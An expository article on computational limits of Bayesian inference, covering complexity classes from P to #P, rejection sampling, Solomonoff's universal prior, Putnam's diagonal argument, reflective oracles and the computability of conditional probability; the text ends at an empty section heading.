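# Computational limits on priors and Bayesian inference, from semicomputable measures to BPP and NP

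## What it takes for a computer to hold and update a probability distribution

Bayesian inference is a method of reasoning under uncertainty. A reasoner starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that gives each possible state of affairs a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. When evidence comes in, the reasoner replaces the prior with a *posterior*, the distribution given the evidence. Bayes' rule fixes what the posterior has to be:

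P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis and e the evidence. P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e) is the sum of P(e | h) × P(h) over every hypothesis. Updating the prior to the posterior is called *conditioning*.

Most of the computation goes into that sum, which has one term for each hypothesis. If a hypothesis is a list of n yes-or-no facts, the sum has 2^n terms. For 300 facts that is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. No computer can store such a distribution as a table. It has to store a shorter representation, such as a program or a formula, and it matters a great deal which operations that representation supports.

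### Four tasks

*Evaluating* a distribution means computing the probability of a given outcome. A distribution is *evaluable* if a program can do this in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *Sampling* a distribution means drawing an outcome at random, with the probability the distribution assigns to it. A distribution is *samplable* if a randomized polynomial-time program can do this. *Conditioning* means obtaining the posterior, which one may then want to evaluate or sample. *Finding the most likely explanation* means identifying the outcome with the highest posterior probability.

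Sampling from a distribution can be easy when evaluating its probabilities is hard, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a program flips 300 coins, runs a complicated check on the result, and prints 1 if the result passes and 0 if it fails. Running the program once produces a sample, but evaluating the probability of a 1 requires working out how many of the 2^300 coin sequences pass. For the reverse case, suppose an enormous sudoku has exactly one solution, and a distribution puts all its weight on that solution. Evaluating the distribution at a filled-in grid only requires checking the grid, while sampling from it requires solving the puzzle.

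### Three coins

Someone flips three fair coins, x1, x2 and x3, and counts heads as true. Each of the eight outcomes has prior probability 1/8. The person then truthfully reports that "(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3)" holds.

| x1 x2 x3 | x1 or x2 | not x1 or x3 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | false | true | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | false | true | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | true | true | 1/4 |
| 0 1 1 | true | true | 1/4 |
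| 1 0 0 | true | false | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | true | true | 1/4 |
| 1 1 0 | true | false | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | true | true | 1/4 |

Four of the eight outcomes are consistent with the evidence e, so P(e) = 4/8. x3 is heads in three of them, so the joint probability of the evidence and heads on x3 is 3/8. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that x3 is heads is (3/8) / (4/8) = 3/4. Choosing one of the four rows uniformly at random samples the posterior. The four rows are equally probable, so each is a most likely explanation.

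The posterior is also more complicated than the prior. Before the report, the coins were independent, so three numbers, one per coin, described the whole distribution. Afterwards the coins are dependent, because x3 is certainly heads if x1 is heads but is still a fair coin if x1 is tails. One number per coin is no longer enough to describe the distribution.

Now suppose there are 300 coins, and the evidence is that a formula with 1,000 clauses is true, where each clause is an "or" of three coins or their negations. The prior is still simple, since every outcome has probability 2^-300 and anyone can sample by flipping the coins. Testing one outcome against the formula takes about a thousand quick steps. But finding a most likely explanation now means finding a solution of the formula, and computing the posterior probability that x3 is heads means dividing the number of solutions in which x3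 is heads by the total number of solutions. If there are no solutions, Bayes' rule divides by zero and the posterior is undefined. A machine that had tested 10^18 outcomes every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of the roughly 10^90 possible outcomes.

Exact conditioning can be hard even when the evidence is certain to be possible. Add one more coin, y, to the example, and let the evidence be "the formula holds, or y is heads". This evidence has probability at least 1/2 whatever the formula is. All 2^300 outcomes with y heads survive, and with y tails only the solutions of the formula survive. If there are S solutions, the posterior probability that y is tails is S / (2^300 + S). With the three-coin formula this comes to 4 / (8 + 4) = 1/3. S can be calculated from the exact posterior, so a program that printed it would solve the counting problem. Approximate conditioning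 can take far less computation. An answer correct to two decimal places might not even show whether the formula has a solution, since S = 0 and S = 10^32 both come out as 0.00.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to condition a samplable prior is *rejection sampling*, which repeatedly draws an outcome from the prior and keeps it only if it fits the evidence. An outcome x that fits the evidence e makes up a fraction P(x) of all draws, and the kept draws make up a fraction P(e). The share of x among the kept draws is therefore P(x) / P(e), which is its posterior probability.

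Each draw survives with probability P(e), so the average wait for a survivor is 1 / P(e) draws, which is two for the three coins. Evidence amounts to k bits if its prior probability is 2^-k, the probability of k heads in a row from a fair coin. A survivor takes 1,024 draws on average with 10 bits of evidence and about 1.1 × 10^15 with 50. At a billion draws per second, that is a microsecond at 10 bits and 13 days at 50. Estimating a posterior probability near 3/4 with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,900 survivors, or two milliseconds at 10 bits and 67 years at 50.

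Rejection sampling does far worse on the 300-coin formula. Each clause involves three coins and excludes one outcome in eight, so 1,000 randomly chosen clauses leave on average a fraction (7/8)^1000, or about 10^-58, of the outcomes. That is still an average of some 10^32 solutions, but a rejection sampler would typically need at least 10^58 draws to find one.

Improbable evidence makes rejection sampling slow because it needs 1 / P(e) attempts on average, but other methods can be faster. If the evidence is that the first 50 coins all came up heads, a program can avoid the 13-day wait by setting those coins to heads and flipping the other 250. Describing which evidence no method can handle requires terms from computability and complexity theory.

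### The classes, from the uncomputable down

The highest level places no limit on running time. A number is *limit-computable* if a program can print an endless series of guesses that converges to it. The guesses may rise and fall, and there need not be a known bound on their error. For example, take two programs, A and B, and let the number be 1 if A eventually stops and B never does, and 0 otherwise. A third program can run both, starting with the guess 0. It changes the guess to 1 if A stops while B is still running, and back to 0 if B stops later. The guesses always settle, but someone who sees a 1 can never be sure that it is final.

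A number is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approximate it from below with guesses that never decrease, even if there is no way to know how close the current guess is. One example is the probability that a program fed with random coin flips eventually stops. Another program can approximate this probability by trying more and more flip sequences for longer and longer, and adding the probability of the flips used whenever a run stops. The total approaches the right answer, but there is in general no way to know how far away it still is, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

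Such programs can also leave some probability missing. For example, if a program prints "0" with probability 1/4, prints "1" with probability 1/4, and otherwise runs forever, the weights of its outputs add up to 1/2. A *semimeasure* assigns weights to strings as a probability distribution does, except that the weights may add up to less than 1. If lower semicomputable weights on finished outputs add up to exactly 1, they are also computable. A program can keep raising its lower bounds on the weights until the bounds total more than 0.99, at which point each bound is within 0.01 of the true weight. Replacing 0.99 with a number closer to 1 gives any precision required.

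A distribution is *computable* if a program can output its probabilities to any requested precision and then halt. A coin that lands heads with probability 1/√2 has a computable distribution, since a program can calculate 1/√2 to any number of digits. The posterior for the 300 coins is also computable if the formula has a solution, because a program can go through all 2^300 outcomes given enough time. Computability theory therefore treats three coins and 300 alike, whereas complexity theory studies how the number of steps grows with the input.

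*#P* (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of counting problems in which each solution is quick to check. One example is counting the ways a firm can give every worker a different job, given as many jobs as workers and a list of who can do what. That count is the permanent of a table of zeros and ones. Leslie Valiant showed that computing it is #P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in #P, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). *PP*, the yes-or-no companion of #P, consists of questions about whether more than half of the candidates are solutions, such as whether most of the 2^300 outcomes satisfy the formula. A machine that could answer PP questions could also count solutions, by varying the threshold to repeatedly halve the range of possible counts.

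*NP* contains the yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is whether Facebook contains 300 users who are all friends with one another. To check a given list of 300 names, a program needs to look up only 44,850 pairs. According to Fortnow, nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, the simplest form of the 300-coin question. The problem is to decide whether a formula with three coins or negations per clause has any solution.

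An NP proof can confirm only a yes answer, so finding a good explanation does not prove that it is the most likely one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Proving that no shorter tour exists took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one processor.

*BPP* contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time program can solve using random numbers, with a small probability of error. One example is deciding whether a long expression built from additions and multiplications is zero for all values of its variables. Multiplying everything out could take too long, but a program can plug in random numbers and check whether the result is zero. If the expression has degree 100 and is not identically zero, and each variable takes a random value from a list of 10,000,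 the result is zero at most one time in a hundred. Ten independent trials reduce the chance of error to at most 10^-20.

Finally, *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time without randomness. One such problem is whether the firm can give every worker a suitable job, even though counting the ways to do so is #P-complete. For formulas with two coins per clause, like the one in the three-coin example, a program can also find a solution, or tell that none exists, in polynomial time, while counting the solutions is #P-complete. So with fair coins and evidence of that form, finding the most likely explanation takes polynomial time, but computing the exact posterior is as hard as any problem in #P.

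An *NP oracle* is a hypothetical subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. Theorists use it to measure how much of a problem's difficulty lies in NP. *P/poly* is the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits, with a separate circuit allowed for each input length. It contains all of BPP. Repeating a BPP program enough times brings its error probability on each n-bit input below 2^-n. Since there are only 2^n such inputs, the random strings that fail on at least one of them make up less than the whole set, so at least one string gives the right answer on every n-bit input. A circuit with that string built in needs no randomness, but this argument provides no method for finding the string.

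### What is proved and what people believe

The upper part of the ladder is settled. Every computable number is lower semicomputable, every lower semicomputable number is limit-computable, and both inclusions are strict. These theorems depend on no conjecture, and faster hardware doesn't change them. Some computable problems have also been proven to lie outside P.

Lower down, theorists have mostly proved that one class contains another. P lies inside both BPP and NP, and each of those lies inside PP. The proof that PP contains NP uses the extra coin y. The statement "the formula holds, or y is heads" is true in more than half of all outcomes exactly when the formula has a solution. Neither BPP nor NP is known to contain the other. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) sets out a proof by Clemens Lautemann that BPP lies in the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*,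 a tower of classes in which "there is" and "for all" alternate. This level is one above NP and contains problems of the form "there is a z such that for all y...". Seinosuke Toda proved that every problem in the hierarchy reduces to #P.

Nobody has shown that any of these classes is larger than P. In his 24 November 2026 post on VP ≠ VNP, Fortnow says it is unknown whether programs can compute #P functions in polynomial time. If they could, P, BPP, NP and PP would all be the same class, and exact inference over 300 coins would be a routine calculation. Most theorists believe that P = BPP, that NP is larger than P, and that counting is harder still. So a theorem that some kind of Bayesian inference is NP-hard means that no polynomial-time algorithm can perform it unless P = NP.

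Such a theorem is also about the worst case. An algorithm puts a problem in P only if it meets its time limit on every input, so if P ≠ NP, any fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs may never come up in practice. Rejection sampling fails completely on formulas with 300 coins and 1,000 random clauses, but ordinary SAT solvers, programs that search for solutions of formulas, usually solve them at once. Fortnow points out in his December post that even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about. Conversely, P = NP might hold through an algorithm too slow to use.

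Showing that a problem is hard on typical inputs, not just on some, requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The usual assumption is that *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can invert on typical outputs. If they exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse, so NP problems could still be hard only on rare and contrived inputs.

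### Where the conjectures stand

P versus NP is open. Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026 that he believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". The usual reasons for believing this are not very deep. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two besides opinion: many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed, and finding one would put all of NP in P. The failed searches are weaker evidence than they were, because they also supported the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about 3-SAT that OpenAI refuted in October 2026.

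Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson 2026). The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote of feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". He and Fortnow disagree about when the question will be settled, but they largely agree on the likely answer, which is what matters to anyone relying on a limit that holds "unless P = NP".

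Whether P = BPP also appears to be open, though here most theorists expect the two classes to be equal. They expect this because of *pseudorandom generators*, efficient programs that stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from random. If very short seeds are enough, a program can avoid randomness by running a BPP algorithm once for every possible seed and taking the majority answer. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson showed in 1997 that suitable generators exist if, as conjectured, some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size.

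A smaller question related to P = BPP has now been settled. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, which means a few dozen or a few hundred bits for an input of length one million. BPL is the same class with random coin flips and a small error probability allowed. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that L = BPL. *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the result as a full derandomization of randomized log space. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) ranks it among the great derandomization conjectures "short of P=BPP". Neither his nor Fortnow's posts on the results of late November report a proof of P = BPP.

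If P = BPP, a deterministic polynomial-time program could estimate, to within a fixed margin, any probability that a randomized polynomial-time program can estimate by repeated sampling. It still could not draw a sample from the distribution, because a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input.

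## Solomonoff's universal prior

The example of the 300 coins specified a prior, but in most problems someone has to choose one. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every problem whose data form a string of bits. It gives each string the probability that a computer running a random program would print it. No program can compute this prior, even with unlimited time.

### Random programs

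A *monotone machine* is a computer that reads its program bit by bit from an input tape, without going back, and writes its output to a second tape, without erasing anything. It may go on reading and printing forever. A monotone machine is *universal* if it can imitate every other one after reading a suitable prefix. Solomonoff's prior, M, gives a string x the probability that a universal monotone machine U prints something starting with x when the bits on its input tape are fair coin flips. As a formula:

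M(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all minimal programs p that make U print something starting with x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and p is minimal if U has read exactly p when it prints the last bit of x. A particular 10-bit program occurs with probability about one in a thousand, and a particular 100-bit program with probability about 8 × 10^-31. Short programs therefore contribute most of the weight, but every program that fits the data contributes some. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, identifies the greater weight of short programs with Occam's razor, and the inclusion of every program that fits with Epicurus' principle of keeping every explanation consistent with the observations.

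A toy machine with three instructions shows how M behaves, since nobody can work out M by hand for a real universal machine. If the first input bit is 0, the machine prints zeros forever. If the first two bits are 10, it prints a single 1 and nothing else. If they are 11, it copies the rest of its input to its output. The output starts with 0 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, and with 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

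M predicts a 1 after x with probability M(x1) / M(x). On the toy machine, "00" has probability 9/16, so after one zero the probability of another is (9/16) / (5/8) = 9/10. After ten zeros it is about 0.9998.

The strings "10" and "11" each have probability 1/16, so their total is 1/8, which is less than the 3/8 for "1". The missing 1/4 is the probability of the instruction that prints a 1 and then stops. Some probability is lost in this way on every universal machine, because some programs print x and then halt, or keep computing without printing anything else. So M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x), and M is a semimeasure.

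### Dominance

M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Let ν be such a semimeasure, and let k be the length of the shortest program that makes U turn the remaining coin flips into samples from ν. The input starts with that program with probability 2^-k, so for every string x

M(x) ≥ 2^-k × ν(x)

If k is 100, M gives every string at least 2^-100 times the probability that ν gives it. This factor is tiny, but it doesn't depend on the length of the string.

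Leonid Levin reached the same result another way. He listed all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, gave each a positive weight so that the weights add up to at most 1, and took the weighted sum. This sum dominates every semimeasure on the list. Hutter points out that a weighted sum over any countable collection of distributions dominates every member, and that M is special because it belongs to the collection it sums over.

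The universal prior can itself be a lower semicomputable semimeasure because a program can list all such semimeasures. The program goes through all programs that print rising lower bounds on the weights of strings, and ignores any increase that would violate the conditions for a semimeasure. Because a semimeasure's probabilities may add up to less than 1, what remains is always a semimeasure, and the list includes every lower semicomputable one. No program can list the computable distributions in this way, because it would have to identify which programs always halt with probabilities that add up to exactly 1.

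### The convergence theorem

Suppose that the data come from a computable distribution μ, and that k is again the length of its shortest program. At each step, M and μ both give a probability that the next bit is 0. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if one squares the difference between the two, takes the average over the sequences μ might produce, and adds up the results over all steps, the total is at most

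(ln 2 / 2) × k + a constant that depends on the machine

The first term is 34.7 for a 100-bit hypothesis. An infinite sum of squares is finite only if the squares shrink to zero, so M's predictions converge to those of μ with probability 1.

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) gives a short proof, with no extra constant, for the case where a program determines the sequence completely. Let a_t be the probability that M gave to the bit that occurred at step t. For any a between 0 and 1, (1 − a)² is at most −(ln a) / 2. The sum of (1 − a_t)² over all steps is therefore at most −1/2 times the natural logarithm of the product of all the a_t. That product is the probability M gives to the whole sequence, which by dominance is at least 2^-k for a k-bit program. The sum is therefore at most (ln 2 / 2) × k, or 34.7 for a 100-bit program.

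This also limits the number of wrong guesses. Someone who always bets on the bit to which M gives the higher probability loses only when a_t is 1/2 or less. Each loss adds at least 1/4 to a total that is at most 34.7, so there can be at most 138 losses. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the same bound as about 1.4 errors per bit of program. Counting losses directly gives a tighter bound of 100, because each loss at least halves the probability that M gives to the sequence so far, and this probability never falls below 2^-100.

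The theorem doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen. A short program can print zeros for 10^20 steps and then switch to the digits of pi, and M will give high probability to the wrong symbol at the switch. The guarantee also covers only computable sources, although M does well on some others. Leike notes that M succeeds in predicting a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number, because it dominates the coins with rational biases, and some of those biases are arbitrarily close to the true one.

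The value of k depends on the choice of universal machine. Any two universal machines can simulate each other by adding a prefix to the program, so their priors dominate each other. But if the prefix is 1,000 bits long, a hypothesis that takes 100 bits on one machine may take 1,100 on the other, which raises the limit on wrong guesses from 100 to 1,100. One can always build a machine that needs a longer program, so no single limit holds for all universal machines.

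### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable prior has the same guarantee. The proof is a diagonal argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963, and Neth (2022) recounts it in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*.

Let p be any computable distribution over infinite sequences of bits. If p gives some finite string probability zero, it fails to dominate a computable distribution that gives that string positive probability. Otherwise, a program can build a sequence D one bit at a time. Given the bits so far, it calculates the probability under p that the next bit is 1. It appends a 0 if this probability is at least 1/2 and a 1 otherwise. Given the bits before it, each bit of D has probability at most 1/2 under p, so the first n bits have probability at most 2^-n.

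But D is computable, because a program has just produced it. So the distribution that puts all its weight on D is computable, and it gives the first n bits of D probability 1. For p to dominate this distribution, 2^-n would have to stay above some fixed positive number for every n, which is impossible.

The construction of D needs one correction, because a program can't always tell whether a computable number is exactly 1/2. The program can instead calculate the probability to within 0.1 and use that estimate. Each bit of D then has probability at most 0.6, so the first n bits together have probability at most 0.6^n, which also shrinks to zero.

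The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. A prior that treats every bit as a fair coin flip always assigns probability 1/2 to a 1, so its D is all zeros. Laplace's rule of succession does learn from data. After k ones in n bits, it assigns probability (k + 1) / (n + 2) to the next bit being 1. Its D is 010101..., and the rule assigns the first ten bits of this sequence a probability of 1 in 2,772.

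*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same construction to prove that M is not computable. Let z be the sequence whose next bit is always the one that M considers less likely. M assigns the first n bits of z a probability of at most 2^-n. If M were computable, z would be computable too, and dominance would keep this probability above some fixed positive number for every n, which contradicts the bound. No program can compute z, but a program can guess each bit and revise its guesses until they eventually settle.

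Putnam had asked for a method that learns every computable pattern and that a program can carry out. M meets the first demand but is only lower semicomputable. In 2019 Tom Sterkenburg examined whether that is close enough to meet the second, and concluded, in words that Neth quotes, that "Putnam's argument stands". If the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1 and are both lower semicomputable, they are also computable, and Putnam's construction applies to them. So the predictions can't be lower semicomputable, even though M is.

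### Why the predictions are harder than the prior

A program can approximate M(x) from below the same way it can approximate the probability that a random program stops, except that it adds 2^-|p| when a program p finishes printing x.

A prediction is the ratio of two such totals. Suppose they are currently 0.01 for x1 and 0.02 for x, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 0.5. Then some slow programs finish printing x0, which adds 0.02 to the total for x, and the estimate drops to 0.25. Later, others finish printing x1, which adds 0.04 to both totals, and the estimate jumps to 0.05 / 0.08 = 0.625. Both totals converge, so their ratio does too, which makes the predictions limit-computable. But no one can tell from the current estimate whether another jump is coming.

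Leike and Hutter prove that no program can approximate M's predictions from below. They use an infinite sequence in which every bit appears twice in a row, but on which M never becomes reliably confident that the second copy will match the first. If M's predictions were lower semicomputable, one could combine its predictions for the first copies with certainty about the second copies to get a lower semicomputable semimeasure. M would have to dominate this semimeasure, so M's probabilities for the second copies would have to multiply to more than zero, but on this sequence they multiply to zero. The convergence theorem doesn't rule out such a sequence, because the sequence is not computable, even though every second bit repeats the one before it.

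There are two ways to remove the missing probability from M. *Normalizing* M means rescaling at every step so that the probabilities of a string's two continuations add up to the probability of the string, while the ratio between them stays the same. The other way is to discard every program that prints only finitely many bits. This leaves the *measure mixture*, whose total is less than 1, but dividing by a constant corrects that.

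On the toy machine, the two methods give different probabilities that the first bit is 1. Normalized M keeps the probability at 3/8. The measure mixture drops the instruction that prints a single 1, which leaves weights of 5/8 for a first bit of 0 and 1/8 for a first bit of 1. Dividing by their total of 3/4 makes the probability of a 1 equal to 1/6.

Leike and Hutter classified all of these versions:

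| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction of what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable, not computable | Limit-computable, not approximable from below or above |
| Normalized M | Limit-computable, not approximable from below or above | The same |
| Measure mixture | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |
| Normalized measure mixture | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |

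Normalized M is at least as large as M on every string, so it dominates everything that M dominates. Its predictions are also no harder to approximate than M's. The measure mixture is harder to approximate because it depends on which programs go on printing forever. A program does so if, for every n, there is a time by which it has printed n bits. A program that looks stuck may print another bit later, and one that is printing may get stuck, so guesses about whether a program prints forever may never settle. Leike and Hutter proved their negative results for the measure mixture only for universal machines that they built for the purpose.

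### Which classes contain a universal prior

Hutter checked whether more powerful kinds of prior cover more hypotheses, comparing seven classes of distributions and semimeasures that range from the computable to the limit-computable. For each of the 49 pairs, he asked whether some member of one class dominates every member of the other, and found that this holds in 15 cases.

All 49 answers follow from four results. M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Normalized M is a limit-computable distribution that also dominates them. No computable semimeasure dominates all computable distributions, and no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable distributions. The proof of the last result can follow Putnam's construction one level higher, giving for each limit-computable prior a limit-computable sequence that defeats it.

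So allowing limit-computable priors, rather than only lower semicomputable ones, does not yield a universal prior for any of the larger classes among the seven. Hutter does mention a class, discovered by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that is larger than the lower semicomputable semimeasures and also has a universal member. He adds that no largest such class exists.

### Do computable approximations suffice?

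Solomonoff held that in practice we need only a program that comes close to M, and he compared the uncomputable ideal to a gold standard. The simplest approximation searches for programs that fit the data, stops after a fixed time, and weights the programs it has found by their length.

Neth argues that this defense conflicts with another that supporters of M need. Critics object that M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Supporters usually answer that the choice stops mattering in the long run. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two distributions assign probability zero to the same events, then with probability 1 the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero as both are updated on the same evidence. Solomonoff priors on different machines dominate each other, so they meet this condition once normalized.

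Computable approximations need not meet this condition. By Putnam's argument, each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and these sequences may differ between approximations. For example, suppose one prior treats every bit as a fair coin flip, while another gives weight 1/2 to that hypothesis and weight 1/2 to the sequence of all zeros. After 20 zeros, the second prior gives a probability of more than 99.999% to the zeros continuing forever, while the first gives this probability zero, however many zeros appear. Neth cites a 2018 theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which shows that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under another, it must also give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two toward maximal disagreement.

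So a supporter of M can have long-run agreement or a usable predictor, but has no guarantee of both. The supporter could accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Neth objects that these approximations would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, although M was supposed to require no assumption beyond computability.

The convergence theorem offers a partial answer, because its proof works for any weighted mixture. If two computable mixtures both give positive weight to the true source, both converge to it, and therefore to each other. If the true source is one of a million computable sources in an equally weighted mixture, the mixture's total expected squared error is at most (ln 1,000,000) / 2, or about 6.9. The predictions of two such mixtures can differ forever only on data from a source that at least one of them leaves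 out. The dilemma is therefore a small problem for someone with good reason to believe that the true source is in the mixture. But that belief is an assumption about the world, and Neth's argument shows that every computable prior needs one.

Giving the program more search time as the data grow does not remove the assumption. The rule for extending the search is part of the program, so the program is still a single computable predictor with its own diagonal sequence. Computing that sequence takes a little longer than running the predictor. Time-penalized versions of M make the restriction explicit by giving less weight to hypotheses that take longer to run.

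*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) reports Sterkenburg's harsher 2018 conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of M's optimality properties. This is right for guarantees that cover all computable sources, but a computable mixture keeps the same kind of guarantee for the sources it includes. Young replies that being uncomputable does not make Solomonoff's method useless as a model, because language models resemble it in structure and predict text remarkably well. The success of language models shows that a great deal of real data contains patterns a computable predictor can find, but it doesn't restore the guarantee for every computable pattern.

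### A prior over priors

Young's August 2026 paper mainly addresses a different shortcoming. M predicts the continuation of one sequence, whereas machine learning usually starts from a collection of separate, unordered examples. Joining them into one string imposes an order and may introduce patterns not in the data. Young instead puts a prior over universal machines, each with its own version of M, and updates their weights using the whole collection.

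If the source of the examples has prior weight 2^-100, the resulting predictor's total excess log loss is at most 100 bits, however many examples there are. Over 10,000 examples, that is an average of at most 0.01 bits per example.

Young also proves that every such mixture is an ordinary Solomonoff prior on some universal machine, and that every ordinary Solomonoff prior can be written as such a mixture, so the construction produces no new priors. The paper clarifies how an ideal predictor would learn from a dataset, but Young says the hierarchical version is just as uncomputable as M. The stronger claim that this version is the ideal method for any unordered collection depends on an extension of de Finetti's theorem, a result about data whose order doesn't matter. Young expects the extension to hold but does not prove it.

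### Worlds that contain other predictors

M can fail when the world contains another user of M. Suppose two people repeatedly play matching pennies, in which each shows one side of a coin and the first player wins if the sides match. The first player uses M to predict the second. The second works out the same predictions and always shows the side that M considers less likely. Those moves form the sequence z, so the first player never learns to predict them. This doesn't contradict dominance, because the second player's behavior depends on M's predictions, which are only limit-computable, and so falls outside the class of hypotheses that M covers. A prior over all limit-computable opponents wouldn't help, since by Hutter's last result it could not itself be limit-computable. Game theorists know this as the *grain of truth problem*, which is to find a large class of strategies that contains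 the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, provided each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others use.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves this problem with a *reflective oracle*, an imagined subroutine that answers questions of the form "does program T print 1 on input x with probability greater than p?", where T may itself call the oracle. The oracle may answer at random when the true probability equals p, which avoids a paradox. If T asks whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0 and then does the opposite, the oracle answers yes or no with equal chances, so T prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and neither answer is wrong.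 If T sometimes fails to print anything, the oracle's answers also assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 in a consistent way. Every program with access to the oracle therefore defines a full probability distribution. Another program of the same kind can sample a weighted mixture of all these distributions, so the prior belongs to its own class. Best responses belong to it as well. By contrast, *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) had shown that an agent choosing the best actions under a version of M is not even limit-computable. One obstacle is detecting when two actions are exactly equally good. An agent with a reflective oracle doesn't need to detect this, because it lets the oracle choose and either choice is fine in a tie.

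Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their program fixes answers to more and more questions at increasing precision, checks them by running the programs concerned for longer and longer, and backtracks when it finds an inconsistency. Each stage has only finitely many options, so every answer eventually settles. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give a fuller proof and show that with such an oracle the class includes every computable distribution and only limit-computable ones. It can't include every limit-computable distribution, because its universal member would then contradict Hutter's result. Bayesian players with these priors approach equilibrium in known repeated games. In unknown games they may never try the actions that would correct a mistaken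 belief, so the convergence proof needs players who occasionally sample a hypothesis from their posterior and act on it for a while. All players must also use the same oracle, but there are many reflective oracles, and they can differ in how they treat programs that never halt. Wyeth and colleagues concede that assuming a common one is hard to justify, but suggest it may be reasonable for members of a shared culture or parts of a single mind.

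## A computable prior whose posterior no program can compute

Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, and so are its predictions, but conditioning can be impossible to compute even when the prior is computable. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, constructed two random quantities whose joint distribution is computable, although no program can compute the distribution of one given the other. The theorem holds even with unlimited time and memory, and it depends on no unproved conjecture. The evidence must be a real number, however, because with finitely many outcomes a program can always add up the terms in Bayes' rule.

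### Evidence with infinitely many digits

No program can read all the digits of a real number x, so a program computes a function of x if, for any requested precision, it prints an answer that precise after reading x to within some margin of error. Every number that fits the same reading gets the same answer, so a computable function must be continuous. For example, a program can confirm that 0.3 is at least 0 once the margin is below 0.3, but if x is 0, no margin is small enough to confirm that x is at least 0. If x has a normal distribution, this failure doesn't matter, because x is 0 with probability zero.

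Bayes' rule can also be undefined when the evidence is a real number. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability zero of equaling any particular x, so the rule divides zero by zero. In 1933 Andrey Kolmogorov defined the posterior for all values of x together, as any function whose average over each range of evidence gives the correct joint probability. If one function satisfies this definition, so does any other that differs from it only on a set of probability zero. If one of these functions is continuous in x, it is the natural choice, because any two continuous ones agree wherever evidence can fall.

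Some posteriors have no continuous version. Suppose a fair coin decides how x is drawn. On heads, x comes from a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, each with positive probability. On tails, x is drawn uniformly from that interval. The posterior probability of heads is 1 if x is a fraction and 0 if it is irrational, but any finite number of digits of x is consistent with both. Ackerman and colleagues show that a program can nevertheless compute the posterior correctly outside a set of x values with arbitrarily small probability, by checking whether x is extremely close to a fraction near the top of the list. Their main theorem constructs a posterior that no program can compute even in this weaker sense, although the posterior has a version that is continuous outside a set of probability zero.

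### Hiding the halting problem in the evidence

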